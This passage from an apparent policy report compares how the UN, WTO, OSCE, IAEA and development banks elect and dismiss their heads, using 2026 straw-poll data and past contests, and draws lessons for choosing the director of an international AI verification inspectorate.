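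These conclusions rest on very few contests. Only six people have headed the IAEA since 1957, partly because Sigvard Eklund served for 20 years and Hans Blix for 16, and Dallafior is only the fifth head of the OPCW. The detailed vote counts come mainly from the IAEA elections of 2009 and 2019 and the CTBTO election of 2020–21. In two of these, the result would have been reversed if one government had voted differently. None was a direct contest between an American and a Chinese candidate. The IAEA's first Director General was American, and Rauf recounts that Cold War rivalry then led members to look for a successor from a neutral country. No citizen of a nuclear-armed great power has held the post since.

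### Ekéus and Blix at the Iraq inspectorate

The blocking rule was much stronger when the Security Council chose a chief weapons inspector for Iraq in 2000. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, needed the Council's approval for his nominee, so any of the five permanent members could stop the appointment. In January he proposed Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat who had led the previous inspectorate in Iraq for six years. Russia, France and China objected. Within days the Council accepted another Swede, Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA.

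The objections eliminated Ekéus, who had a reputation for tough inspections in Iraq, but the post was still filled because all five permanent members accepted Blix, another experienced candidate. Blix was not an obviously weak inspector. In early 2003, while the United States was arguing for war, he criticised Iraq for incomplete cooperation but refused to conclude that it still had banned weapons. His caution suited the governments that had rejected Ekéus. It was also justified, since American-led search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion.

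## Election records under consensus and veto

The Security Council needed only days to agree on Blix in place of Ekéus, because all five permanent members could accept him. In 2020 two other organisations failed to find an acceptable candidate in time and spent months without a head. By early December 2026 the United Nations was also close to being left without a head.

### How the WTO looks for consensus

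The World Trade Organization (WTO) had 164 members in 2020, and any of them could block a candidate for Director-General by formally objecting at the meeting. If consensus fails, the WTO's founding agreement allows members to decide by a simple majority of the votes cast.

In 1999 the members of the World Trade Organization were divided between a candidate from New Zealand and one from Thailand, so they gave each a three-year term as head. Three years later they adopted a detailed procedure. Governments nominate candidates, who present themselves to the membership. The chair of the General Council, on which every member sits, and two colleagues then meet each delegation privately and ask which candidates it prefers. Delegates call these meetings "confessionals". The chair looks for the candidate with the broadest support, judged by the number of members in favor and their spread across regions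 and across rich and poor countries. After each round the chair names the candidates least likely to attract consensus, and members expect them to withdraw.

If the deadline passes without agreement, members can vote as a last resort. The procedure doesn't specify a voting method, so members would have to work one out at the time, and it describes any such vote as an exception that sets no precedent.

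### Six months without a Director-General

Roberto Azevêdo of Brazil announced in May 2020 that he would leave on 31 August, a year before his term ended. Eight governments nominated candidates to succeed him. The members were supposed to choose an acting head from his four deputies, who came from the United States, China, Germany and Nigeria, but they could not agree. The United States reportedly insisted on the American deputy, Alan Wolff, and China was reportedly among those that resisted. From 1 September the four deputies each continued to run their own divisions, and nobody ran the organisation as a whole.

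The confessionals reduced the field from eight candidates to five and then to two. The finalists were Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former finance minister of Nigeria, and Yoo Myung-hee, the trade minister of South Korea. On 28 October the chair, David Walker of New Zealand, reported that Okonjo-Iweala was the candidate most likely to attract consensus. Only the United States objected. It argued that the WTO needed someone with direct experience of trade policy and said it would continue to support Yoo.

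Walker had called a meeting for 9 November to make the appointment, but he postponed it, citing pandemic restrictions among other reasons. By then Joe Biden had won the American presidential election. Yoo withdrew on 5 February 2021, and Biden's government announced its support for Okonjo-Iweala the same day. The members appointed Okonjo-Iweala on 15 February, and she took office on 1 March, six months after Azevêdo left.

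The United States blocked the appointment on its own, but it got neither Yoo as Director-General nor Wolff as acting head. The dispute over the acting head is the most relevant part for an AI inspectorate because it set the United States and China against each other over a temporary job. The WTO's rule for filling a vacancy required the same consensus as the appointment itself, so it was useless when members were divided.

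The WTO could withstand a six-month gap in leadership better than an inspectorate could, because its members negotiate trade rules themselves and its head has little power to act without them. If only the director of an AI body could order a contested visit, a superpower could prevent such visits for six months by objecting to a candidate.

### Why the members did not vote

Okonjo-Iweala could have been appointed by a simple majority vote in November 2020. Walker's consultations suggested that she would have won easily, but nobody forced a vote.

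The procedure was partly to blame because it did not specify a voting method. Members would have had to agree on the ballot and its timing before voting on the candidate, and the United States could have objected at each step. A majority could legally have overruled those objections too, so the main obstacles were political.

Most governments wanted to preserve their own power to block. The WTO makes trade rules by consensus, so India or a small island state can refuse a rule that would hurt it. Once members had outvoted the United States on the Director-General, someone might have proposed a vote on farm subsidies, whatever the procedure said about precedent. Members had already chosen not to outvote the United States over the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal. From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear an appeal.

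It was also unclear what a vote would achieve. President Trump had threatened to leave the WTO, and a Director-General elected against his wishes would have had to deal with his government from the first day. The American election was only six days after Walker's announcement, so the members would not have to wait long to learn who won.

The deadlock ended because the American government changed. If Trump had won in 2020, the members would have had to choose between a vote and a very long vacancy, and it is impossible to know which they would have chosen. The case is good evidence that one superpower can keep a post empty under consensus, but weak evidence that consensus eventually produces an appointment. The members seem to have learned to act early. In November 2024 they gave Okonjo-Iweala a second term, nine months before her first expired and before Trump returned to office.

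A reserve vote puts little pressure on a superpower that does not expect other members to use it. An AI treaty could make the threat of a vote more credible by fixing the date, majority and balloting method in advance, so that the vote takes place unless members agree to cancel it. WTO members, by contrast, had to act to hold a vote.

### Nine votes and no veto

At the UN, only five states can single-handedly block a candidate for Secretary-General. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, quoted in Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026), the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". The recommendation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Assembly has never rejected the Council's choice, according to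 The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

Even without a veto, seven of the Security Council's 15 members can block a candidate by withholding their votes, because a candidate needs nine. That number stays the same when members abstain, whereas at the IAEA abstentions lower the number of votes needed. An elected member's abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote, but a permanent member that abstains instead of voting no avoids vetoing the candidate.

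Before any formal decision, the Council holds straw polls in which each member marks "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion" for every candidate. In some rounds the permanent members use red ballots, which reveal possible vetoes. The red ballots distinguish permanent members from elected ones but do not identify countries, according to Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026). The Council's president announces only that a poll has taken place, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The results leak anyway, and Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the figures from the first poll were out immediately.

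### Ten straw polls in 2026

António Guterres of Portugal will finish his second term as Secretary-General on 31 December 2026. The Council held its first straw poll on his successor on 30 July and its tenth on 30 November. The table gives the leaked counts of "encourage" and "discourage" ballots for the four strongest candidates. For the three polls with red ballots, the number in brackets is how many permanent members opposed the candidate.

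| Poll | Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 10–1 | 9–2 | 7–2 | – |
| 21 August | 7–4 | 8–3 | 7–6 | – |
| 18 September | 9–5 | 8–6 | 5–8 | – |
| 29 September | 10–3 | 8–6 | 8–7 | – |
| 7 October | 9–6 | 5–9 | 6–7 | – |
| 16 October | 9–5 (2) | 8–6 (2) | 8–6 (2) | – |
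| 30 October | 11–4 | 8–6 | 9–4 | 7–6 |
| 5 November | 12–3 | 8–5 | 9–4 | 7–6 |
| 20 November | 10–4 (2) | 6–6 (2) | 8–6 (3) | 7–6 (3) |
| 30 November | 11–4 (2) | 8–5 or 8–7 (2 or 3) | 7–8 (3) | 8–5 (1) |

Reports of the tenth poll agree on the results for Grynspan, Grossi and Nusseibeh but not for Rodrigues Birkett. The Associated Press story in Business Standard, *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, lists five members against her, two of them permanent. Khaleej Times' *UN chief race* (2026) lists seven against, also with two permanent, and JNS's *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* lists seven with three permanent. Seven seems more likely, since two of the three reports give it and a reporter could have mistakenly copied the five from Nusseibeh's result. The difference has no practical effect, because one veto would stop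 her.

Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led nine of the ten polls. Her 11 votes on 30 November were two more than the nine required and would also have met a two-thirds rule. But two permanent members opposed her each time the Council used red ballots. Her best result, 12 to 3, came in a poll with unmarked ballots and, on its own, would have suggested that she was close to winning.

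The early polls also made every candidate look more acceptable than they were. *UN Security Council conducts first straw poll*, by 1 for 8 Billion, a campaign for a more open selection, noted that the July ballots did not show which votes came from permanent members. Many governments had also not yet taken a position. In July, four members had no opinion of Grynspan and only one opposed her. By 7 October, all 15 had taken a side and six opposed her, although her support had fallen only from ten to nine.

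Nusseibeh joined the race only in late October. In the tenth poll, the number of permanent members opposing her fell from three to one, and JNS concluded that she would win if this last opponent changed its mind, but that is true only if the opponent votes for her. If it abstained, she would face no veto but would have eight votes, one too few. She could then get the ninth from one of the two permanent members that had no opinion. Grynspan already has enough votes and needs both permanent members opposing her to abstain.

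On 20 November the permanent members opposed candidates more often than the elected members did. They marked "discourage" on 26 of their 40 ballots (65 per cent), compared with 43 of 80 (54 per cent) for the ten elected members. They may simply have liked the candidates less. But opposing a candidate also gives a permanent member much more bargaining power than an elected one, because its government can offer to drop its opposition in return for a senior post or a promise about policy.

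The UN also has no equivalent of the WTO's expectation that weak candidates withdraw after each round. After the ninth poll, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called on candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*). Eight candidates were still in the race for the tenth, including Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador, who had never received more than one vote in the nine earlier polls. A larger field makes it easier for a government to avoid choosing between the two or three people who could win, though it does not prevent agreement. WTO members, by contrast, knew by October 2020 which government was blocking which candidate.

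### The position in early December

The Council had still not recommended anyone by 4 December. The tenth poll equalled the record set in 1996, when the United States vetoed Boutros-Ghali, according to *UAE's Nusseibeh makes gains in race to become next UN leader* (2026) in The National, an Emirati newspaper. At least one permanent member opposed each candidate. A diplomat told the newspaper that Nusseibeh's remaining opponent was probably Britain, but this is hard to check because the ballot is secret.

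A December decision would not be unusual. Business Standard lists three earlier ones, including the recommendation of Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971, less than two weeks before he took office. Waltz said all 15 members wanted to decide before the end of the year. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention think tank, had expected a deal before Christmas, but he told the Associated Press that a vacancy was becoming more credible "with each passing day".

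The UN Charter has no provision for a vacancy. Waltz has mentioned a caretaker, and a Russian official has mentioned temporarily extending Guterres's term or naming another official. The General Assembly has improvised before, when it extended Trygve Lie's term in 1950 and appointed U Thant as acting Secretary-General in 1961. A caretaker would probably depend more on the great powers than an elected Secretary-General does, because a caretaker has no fixed term and might hope for the permanent job.

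Without a head, the UN's staff could continue most of their work, but Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told Reuters that nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget (report carried in The Straits Times). The harm from a vacancy would grow with time, which gives an advantage to whichever government minds it least. Minh-Thu Pham, a former adviser to Kofi Annan, told The National that "the calendar is becoming a bargaining chip". There is no evidence that any permanent member wants the post empty, but one that did could oppose every candidate in the straw polls without giving a reason or revealing which ballot was its own.

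### An inspector who wants another job

Grossi has been a candidate for UN Secretary-General for more than a year while running the IAEA. Argentina nominated him on 26 November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. A photograph in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) shows him still giving a news conference as Director General on 18 November 2026. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can end his candidacy, and all five normally sit on the IAEA Board that receives his reports.

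He therefore has a reason to avoid offending any of them, whether or not he acts on it. Even an honest report may look like campaigning. Tehran can call criticism of Iran a bid for American support, and Washington can call caution a bid for support from Russia and China.

Three of the five veto holders opposed him in the 30 November poll, one more than in mid-October, so he doesn't seem to have pleased them. But this is weak evidence about whether he tried. He may have lost support because he reported things that a veto holder disliked, or for reasons unrelated to the IAEA, such as many governments' wish to choose a woman. The veto holders also want different things from him. On Iran, a report that satisfies the United States may well annoy Russia, so a candidate who needs both has more reason to be vague than to take a side.

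The problem would be worse in an AI inspectorate, because its director would report on the United States and China themselves. Either country would resent a director who exposed its hidden training run, and could later veto that director's candidacy for Secretary-General. A director who hoped for that job would therefore be safest finding nothing serious in either country.

A-Baki has promised to serve only one term if elected, because a single term "frees the next secretary-general to make hard choices", as Khaleej Times quotes her. A leader who keeps such a promise won't seek a second term but may still hope for a better job elsewhere. A treaty could require directors to resign before accepting a nomination, or bar member states from nominating them for other international posts until some years after they leave. Either rule would deter some able people, and a government could still reward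 a former director with a job in a company or a university. But nominations are public and easy to verify, so this is one of the simpler conflicts of interest to regulate.

### Small states and the OSCE

Consensus gives every state a veto, which only the great powers have in the UN. In 2020, smaller states used theirs to leave the four top posts at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) vacant. The OSCE has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia, and all of Europe and Central Asia. They appoint by consensus the Secretary General and three officials who monitor how the states treat their own people. One runs the office that observes elections, another reports on media freedom, and the third works on the rights of national minorities.

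Governments had agreed on all four as a package in 2017, and all four terms ended on 18 July 2020. Azerbaijan objected to a further term for Harlem Désir, the French official responsible for media freedom, complaining that he criticised the country too much. Tajikistan supported the objection. Tajikistan and Turkey also opposed the head of the elections office, Ingibjörg Sólrún Gísladóttir of Iceland, angry that her office had admitted groups they regarded as extremist to its conferences. With two of the four officials opposed, other states would not extend the remaining two on their own. The members also failed to agree on a short extension to give themselves more time.

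The four posts stayed empty until ministers filled them in December. During those months Belarus held a disputed presidential election and Azerbaijan fought Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. A Secretary General probably would not have changed the course of either, since American, Russian and French diplomats led the OSCE's mediation over Nagorno-Karabakh. Senior staff kept the offices running, but they had less standing with governments than an appointed head. The members kept the rule, and the same four posts were vacant again from September to December 2024.

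The objections in 2020 came from governments that the officials had criticised or offended in the course of their work. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking a renewal would have taken 20 of the 57 states, so Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Turkey would have needed 17 more. In an AI inspectorate that worked by consensus, any country with a large data centre could respond to an unwelcome finding by blocking a renewal. A superpower could avoid objecting openly by asking a government that depended on it for chips or loans to object instead, and the other members would have trouble proving where the objection came from.

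The OSCE case also shows a risk in filling the director's post together with other senior jobs. If appointments require consensus and all the terms end on the same day, an objection to one official can lead to the others being blocked too. Staggered terms would reduce this risk but give governments fewer posts to trade at any one time.

### Does an unopposed head have more authority?

The main argument for consensus is that a head whom nobody opposed can speak for the whole membership. This matters for an inspectorate because a director elected against American or Chinese wishes may be refused access to that country's data centres. The search for consensus may also turn up a better candidate than the two camps first proposed. Gowan defends the UN's procedure on similar grounds. In the same Reuters report, published by The Straits Times, he said that the method is not rational, but that the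 great powers may only heed a Secretary-General chosen through such untidy bargaining.

Guterres is an awkward example for this defence. In the last straw poll of 2016 he had 13 votes in favour and none against, so no permanent member opposed him. According to the same Reuters report, critics now think he has little influence because he fell out with both Washington and Moscow. All 57 OSCE states agreed to the organisation's officials in 2017, but that did not protect them three years later. Governments change, and an official who does the job properly will give some of them new reasons to object.

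A government that supports the appointment of an organisation's head may still obstruct the organisation's work. Biden's government supported Okonjo-Iweala's appointment but kept blocking judges for the Appellate Body throughout its four years. A superpower could likewise welcome a new head of an AI verification body and then refuse the first difficult inspection.

A contested election does not seem to do lasting harm. At the IAEA, Amano won in 2009 with 11 states voting against him, and nobody opposed his third term eight years later. This is only one case, but it suggests that a director can gain authority in office. Candidates whom veto holders accept are also not always timid. In 1953 the permanent members accepted Dag Hammarskjöld as UN Secretary-General because they took him for a quiet administrator. He acted so independently in the Congo crisis that the Soviet Union demanded his resignation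 in 1960.

The records do support a weaker claim, that seeking consensus before a vote is worthwhile. The OPCW did this in 2025 and had agreed on Dallafior nine months before her term began. An objecting state there knew that a two-thirds majority could outvote it, and that the other members were willing to vote because they had done so on much more divisive matters, such as suspending some of Syria's rights in 2021. WTO members could have held a vote even more easily in 2020, but they had avoided votes for decades, and the United States could safely assume that they would avoid this one.

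## Election records under weighted voting and double majorities

In 2012, eight years before the WTO contest, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala stood for president of the World Bank, which lends to developing countries. Her main rival was Jim Yong Kim, an American doctor and university president whom Barack Obama's government had nominated. Kim won the post at the Bank, where votes depend mostly on shareholding. In the later WTO contest, the United States was able to delay Okonjo-Iweala's appointment but not prevent it.

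### The World Bank and its American presidents

The World Bank's 25 executive directors choose the president by a simple majority of votes. A few large members each have their own director, and the other countries form groups whose director casts all the group's votes. The United States held 16.05 per cent of the votes in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* (2026). China has about 6 per cent, and European countries, including Britain, together have roughly 30 per cent.

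The United States and Europe together hold about 46 per cent of the votes, just short of a majority, and Japan's roughly 7 per cent would give them one. A candidate they both oppose needs nearly all of the other 54 per cent. Japan, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and most of Africa would have to vote together, which they have never done. Nigeria, South Africa and Angola nominated Okonjo-Iweala, but African countries hold few shares.

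Europe had its own reason to support Kim. Under an unwritten bargain, an American runs the World Bank and a European runs the IMF, which lends to countries in financial crisis. The Bretton Woods Project (2024) calls this "gentleman's agreement" illegitimate and neo-colonial. The United States had 35 per cent of the World Bank's votes in 1947, according to Lichtenstein (2018), in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context*. Its share has since fallen by more than half, but it has always kept the presidency. Power indices, such as those Petróczy and Leech calculated for the IMF, don't explain this either, because they leave out standing deals between members.

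An AI superpower with, say, 30 per cent of the votes in an inspectorate could make a similar deal if it had another post to offer. It might promise a bloc of allies the top job in another organisation in return for their support. The treaty could not prevent this, because the other appointment would be made outside the inspectorate.

Lichtenstein notes that until 2012 the World Bank announced every choice of president as unanimous. That year it acknowledged several nominees and said that the finalists had received support from different members. It did not publish a count, so nobody outside the board can say how close Okonjo-Iweala came to winning.

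### What consensus means at the IMF

The IMF's rule is nearly the same. Its board of 25 directors may select the Managing Director by a majority of the votes cast but aims for consensus, according to the IMF (2024). If there are more than three candidates, the board draws up a shortlist based on directors' support, again taking voting weights into account. The United States has 16.5 per cent of the votes, Japan and China about 6 per cent each, and Europe again roughly 30 per cent.

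Dominique Strauss-Kahn of France resigned as Managing Director of the IMF in May 2011. The French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, and the head of Mexico's central bank, Agustín Carstens, were the only candidates to succeed him. Lagarde gained the support of China, Russia and Brazil as well as Europe. The United States did not reveal its preference until the end, but the result had been a foregone conclusion for weeks, according to Inter Press Service's *Lagarde Takes Helm of IMF Amidst Multiple Crises* (2011). On 28 June, two days before the scheduled vote, the board announced that it had chosen her by consensus. In the IMF's *Statement by Agustín Carstens* (2011), Carstens congratulated her and asked for "meaningful progress in strengthening the governance of the institution".

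Consensus at the WTO gave every member a veto, so one member could hold up an appointment for months. The IMF also appoints by consensus, but directors who prefer the losing candidate know they would be outvoted and gain little by objecting, so its consensus works much like majority rule.

China seems to have gained a senior post from the 2011 contest. That July, Lagarde created an additional post of Deputy Managing Director and chose a Chinese official for it. A Chinese citizen has held the post ever since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). The timing suggests that the post was a reward for China's support but doesn't prove it, since China's growing economy was reason enough to create the post. The First Deputy Managing Director is by custom an American, so the United States has always had a senior official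 alongside a head from another continent.

The next contests were less open. In 2024 Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria was the only nominee for a second term, and the board chose her by consensus (IMF 2024). The Bretton Woods Project had argued that other candidates were unlikely to run because she already appeared to have the largest shareholders' support. Ngaire Woods, an Oxford scholar of international institutions, welcomed the reappointment in Diplomatic Courier but thought the process revealed a major flaw in the IMF's governance.

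### China's veto at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) partly because it was dissatisfied with its share of the votes in older development banks. The AIIB opened in Beijing in 2016, and neither the United States nor Japan is a member. Each member has one governor. Under Article 29 of the bank's charter, electing a president requires the support of two-thirds of all governors, who must together hold at least three-quarters of all votes. The same double majority can suspend or dismiss the president.

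Any member with more than a quarter of the votes can therefore block both an election and a dismissal on its own, and only China has that many. Its share was 26.06 per cent when the bank was founded, according to the Center for Global Development, and 26.54 per cent in June 2025, according to The Week's *China's former Vice Finance Minister Zou Jiayi is AIIB's new President* (2025). The Congressional Research Service put it at 26.4 per cent a year later. India has the next largest share, at less than 8 per cent.

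China's share would fall below a quarter if other members acquired new votes equal to only about 6 per cent of the present total. But increasing the bank's capital also requires the three-quarters majority, so China can block the change most likely to end its veto.

But China cannot choose a president alone. If all 110 approved members have a governor, a candidate needs the votes of 74 governors. Both counts cover the whole membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Lichtenstein, the bank's first general counsel, points out that the rule ensures broad support for the winner while allowing one or a few shareholders to veto a candidate.

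The 2025 election did not test any of this. AIIB's governors elected Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice minister of finance, on 24 June, almost seven months before the post fell vacant. AIIB's *Zou Jiayi Elected as President of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2025) contains no vote count, but the Embassy of Serbia in Beijing's *Ambassador Stefanovic participated in the meeting of the Board of Governors* (2025) records that the governors elected her by acclamation. The Maldives Ministry of Finance and Planning's *Minister of Finance and Planning Participates in AIIB Governors’ Special Session* (2025) refers to an interview with "the candidate", which suggests that she was the only one. Under AIIB's *Rules for the Election of the President* (2019), a sole nominee can win by acclamation only if no governor requests a formal vote, so apparently none did.

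Both of AIIB's presidents have been Chinese, although the charter requires only that the president come from a member in the region. Other governments presumably saw no point in nominating someone whom China could reject. This does not show that the presidents take orders from Beijing. In *AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power* (2026), the German campaign group Urgewald objects that Zou, the second president, sits on the Communist Party's Central Committee. Like Zou, her predecessor, Jin Liqun, had been a vice minister of finance, so the change may be smaller than Urgewald suggests. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications director resigned and alleged that the party dominated the bank. The bank rejected the claim, but Canada suspended its participation. Britain, Germany and Italy were still sending representatives in 2025.

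China's veto at AIIB lets it block both the appointment and the dismissal of the president. For an inspectorate, the power to block a dismissal would be more worrying. Under AIIB's rule, a superpower with 26 per cent of the votes could keep a director in office even if every other state wanted to remove them. This is less of a problem for a development bank, because its president doesn't judge whether the largest shareholder has broken a treaty.

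AIIB's rules on vacancies are better than the WTO's. If a sole candidate fails to win, the governors consult and vote once more. If the candidate fails again, they start over with new nominations. In the meantime, the longest-serving vice-president willing to do the job acts as president, so members don't have to agree on a stand-in. But the rules set no final deadline for filling the post.

### Double majorities at the regional banks

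The Asian Development Bank (ADB) and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) elect their presidents under a milder double majority. Article 34 of ADB's charter and Article 30 of the EBRD's require support from a majority of all governors, who must together hold a majority of all votes. Dismissal requires two-thirds of both, which makes it harder than election, as the Venice Commission recommends for ombudsmen.

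| Institution | To elect | To dismiss | Largest share of votes | Heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Majority of votes on the board | Same | United States, 16% | All American |
| IMF | Majority of votes on the board | Same | United States, 16.5% | All European |
| ADB | Majority of governors and of votes | Two-thirds of both | Japan and United States, about 13% each | All Japanese |
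| EBRD | Majority of governors and of votes | Two-thirds of both | United States, about 10% | All European |
| AIIB | Two-thirds of governors, three-quarters of votes | Same | China, 26.4% | Both Chinese |

The nationality of the heads follows a fixed pattern under every rule in the table. Only China, at AIIB, can block an election by itself, yet Japan has kept ADB's presidency since 1966 with about half of China's AIIB share, and a majority of governors has had to agree each time. In 2024 there was again only one nominee, Masato Kanda. A double majority lets small states reject the customary candidate, but most of ADB's borrowers seem to prefer good relations with a large lender to a contest for its presidency.

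The EBRD has had contested elections. Its first five presidents were French or German. In 2012 five people stood, including the German incumbent, Thomas Mirow, and Suma Chakrabarti, a British civil servant, won. The European Union's governments had failed to agree on a common candidate, but the double majority still produced a result without a long vacancy. However, all five candidates were European, and no great power had much to lose from any of them.

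The Inter-American Development Bank's 2020 election is closer to what an AI body might face. The United States has 30 per cent of the votes, but by custom the president had always been a Latin American. Donald Trump's government broke with this by nominating an American official, Mauricio Claver-Carone. To win, he needed a majority of the total votes and the support of a majority of the 28 members from the Americas. Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Costa Rica wanted to postpone the election. Some opponents considered blocking it by staying away, because the meeting was valid only if members with three-quarters of the votes attended.

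The opponents could not gather enough states for a boycott. Claver-Carone won with about two-thirds of the votes and most of the countries in the region, many of them small states in Central America and the Caribbean. (The governors dismissed him two years later.) The count of states is supposed to protect small members from a large one, but it did not protect the custom because the small members voted with the United States. The quorum potentially gave the opponents an easier way to block him, since members with just over a quarter of the votes could have stopped the meeting by staying away, while blocking him on votes alone would have taken half. A drafter who adds a double majority to an AI treaty should check that the quorum doesn't create an easier veto.

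### Why the IMF has not adopted one

Campaigners, including the Bretton Woods Project in its 2007 briefing, have long wanted a double majority for the IMF. In 2009 a committee under Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, recommended double majorities for a wider range of the IMF's decisions. The proposal appears never to have reached a formal vote.

Adopting a double majority at the IMF would have required amending its founding articles. An amendment itself needs a double majority of three-fifths of the members and 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block it alone. European governments also had a motive to resist, because most of the IMF's 191 members are developing countries, and counting members would have threatened Europe's hold on the top post. Members redistributed some votes instead. The reforms after the 2008 financial crisis made China the third-largest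 member, but the US Congress took five years to approve the main package.

A double majority would be easier to adopt when an AI treaty is first negotiated than to add later, because there would be no incumbent to protect yet. The same amendment clause would then preserve the double majority, or whatever else the superpowers had obtained in that negotiation.

### Do the largest shareholder's friends get better terms?

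If a dominant shareholder influences how an organisation treats countries, the shareholder's allies should receive easier loans. Economists and political scientists have tested this many times. The Congressional Research Service concludes from several of their studies that the United States has considerable informal influence and that its allies tend to obtain more favourable programmes.

One of the studies it lists is *Independent Actor or Agent?* (2007) by Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen. They counted the policy conditions in 206 letters that 38 governments sent to the IMF between 1997 and 2003 and compared these counts with how often each government voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. Closer allies had fewer conditions. But governments friendly to the United States may also have run their economies in ways the IMF liked, in which case politics would not be the cause.

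Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland reduced this problem in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) by using temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Countries obtain these seats partly by regional rotation, and holding one makes a country briefly valuable to the great powers. In a sample of up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, Council members received about 30 per cent fewer conditions. This is fairly strong evidence that politics affects loan terms, though it suggests influence by the IMF's major shareholders as a group, not by the United States alone.

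Neither study isolates the role of the head. No statistical comparison could easily do so, because every World Bank president has been American and no IMF Managing Director has been. But countries friendly to the United States also do well at the IMF under European heads, so control of the top post is not necessary for this kind of influence.

Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan suggest another route to influence in *Pleasing the Principal* (2021). They found that World Bank borrowers that voted with the United States at the UN had to carry out fewer reforms, and in softer areas, but found no sign that the United States intervened on these countries' behalf in return for favours. Their proposed explanation is that the bank's staff design programmes to suit American preferences without being asked, perhaps without noticing. An inspectorate's staff could likewise choose sites and word findings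 to suit a superpower, even under a director whom both superpowers had accepted.

China's ranking in *Doing Business*, a World Bank report that compared how easy countries made it to run a company, resembles an inspector's finding even more closely. In 2021 a law firm working for the bank's board concluded that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition. China had complained about its rank, and the bank was seeking its support for a capital increase. Staff changed some of the data, and China came 78th instead of 85th. Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her role, and the IMF's board kept her as Managing Director after its own review. China had less than 5 per cent of the bank's votes and no power over the choice of its president, an American, but it had money that the bank wanted.

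### What would set the weights in an AI body

Development banks weight votes by capital because members provide the money at risk. An inspectorate has no equally natural basis for weighting votes. The most likely candidates are computing power, contributions and population, and each would favour different states.

Weights based on computing power would give the most votes to the states with the most to inspect. If the United States had 60% of advanced chips and China had 20%, the United States could elect the director alone by simple majority and block anyone under a stricter rule. Inspectors' figures would also determine how many votes each state had in the next election. A state that hid 10,000 chips would lose the votes that went with them, which is a mild incentive to be honest, but it would gain those votes if inspectors found the chips, so the treaty would need to withhold votes for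 undeclared hardware. It would also have to settle whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts for the United States or for the host.

Financial contributions are easier to measure, but an inspectorate would cost far less than a bank. If it cost $400 million a year, either superpower could obtain 35 per cent of the votes for $140 million a year, a trivial sum for its government and possibly less than the value of a hidden training run. A treaty can separate money from votes, as the IMF partly does. China has committed about $63 billion in supplementary funds to the IMF without gaining any votes, according to the Congressional Research Service. A treaty can also penalise late payment, as the AIIB does by reducing a member's share votes in proportion to what it owes.

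Weighting votes by population would not reward countries for owning data centres, but it would give China about four times as many votes as the United States. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people and the United States about 4 per cent. India, which has few of the largest AI developers, would have slightly more votes than China. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to give its main rival so much more say in choosing who inspects American companies.

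The weights would need updating whatever measure they were based on. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, while its voting shares at the IMF and the World Bank lagged far behind. States' shares of computing power can change much faster. Automatic recalculation would keep the weights accurate, but a state about to lose its veto would know the date in advance and could press before then for a director who would stay in office for a long time.

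Many banks reduce the effect of their weights by giving every member an equal number of *basic votes*. The World Bank originally gave each member 250. As it issued more shares, these fell from about 11 per cent of all votes to less than 3 per cent, until members fixed them at 5.55 per cent. AIIB fixes them at 12 per cent and ADB at 20 per cent. The share of basic votes can decide whether a superpower has a veto. In a body of 50 states that requires two-thirds of the votes, a superpower with 37 per cent of the weighted votes would have 35.1 per cent of the total under the World Bank's figure, enough to block a decision alone. Under AIIB's figure it would have 32.8 per cent and would need a partner to block one.

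Negotiators could also agree to give the two rivals equal votes instead of looking for an objective measure. Japan and China did this in the emergency currency fund they share with South Korea and the ten south-east Asian members. Japan and China each have 28.41 per cent of the votes, counting Hong Kong's separate contribution with China's, according to AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026). The ten south-east Asian members together also have 28.41 per cent, and South Korea has the rest. Under a two-thirds rule, neither Japan nor China could block a decision alone, and the two together could not pass one without other votes. The United States might refuse equal votes while it is ahead in computing power, but they would be a smaller concession than a Chinese veto.

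## Secret ballots of the whole membership, and contests between the United States and China

A superpower has a large share of the votes at a bank with weighted voting, but only one of nearly 200 where every state has one vote. There it has to win over other governments, by argument if it can and otherwise with money or threats. Many UN agencies elect their heads by secret ballot, which makes money and threats much less useful.

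### Why a superpower can't check a secret vote

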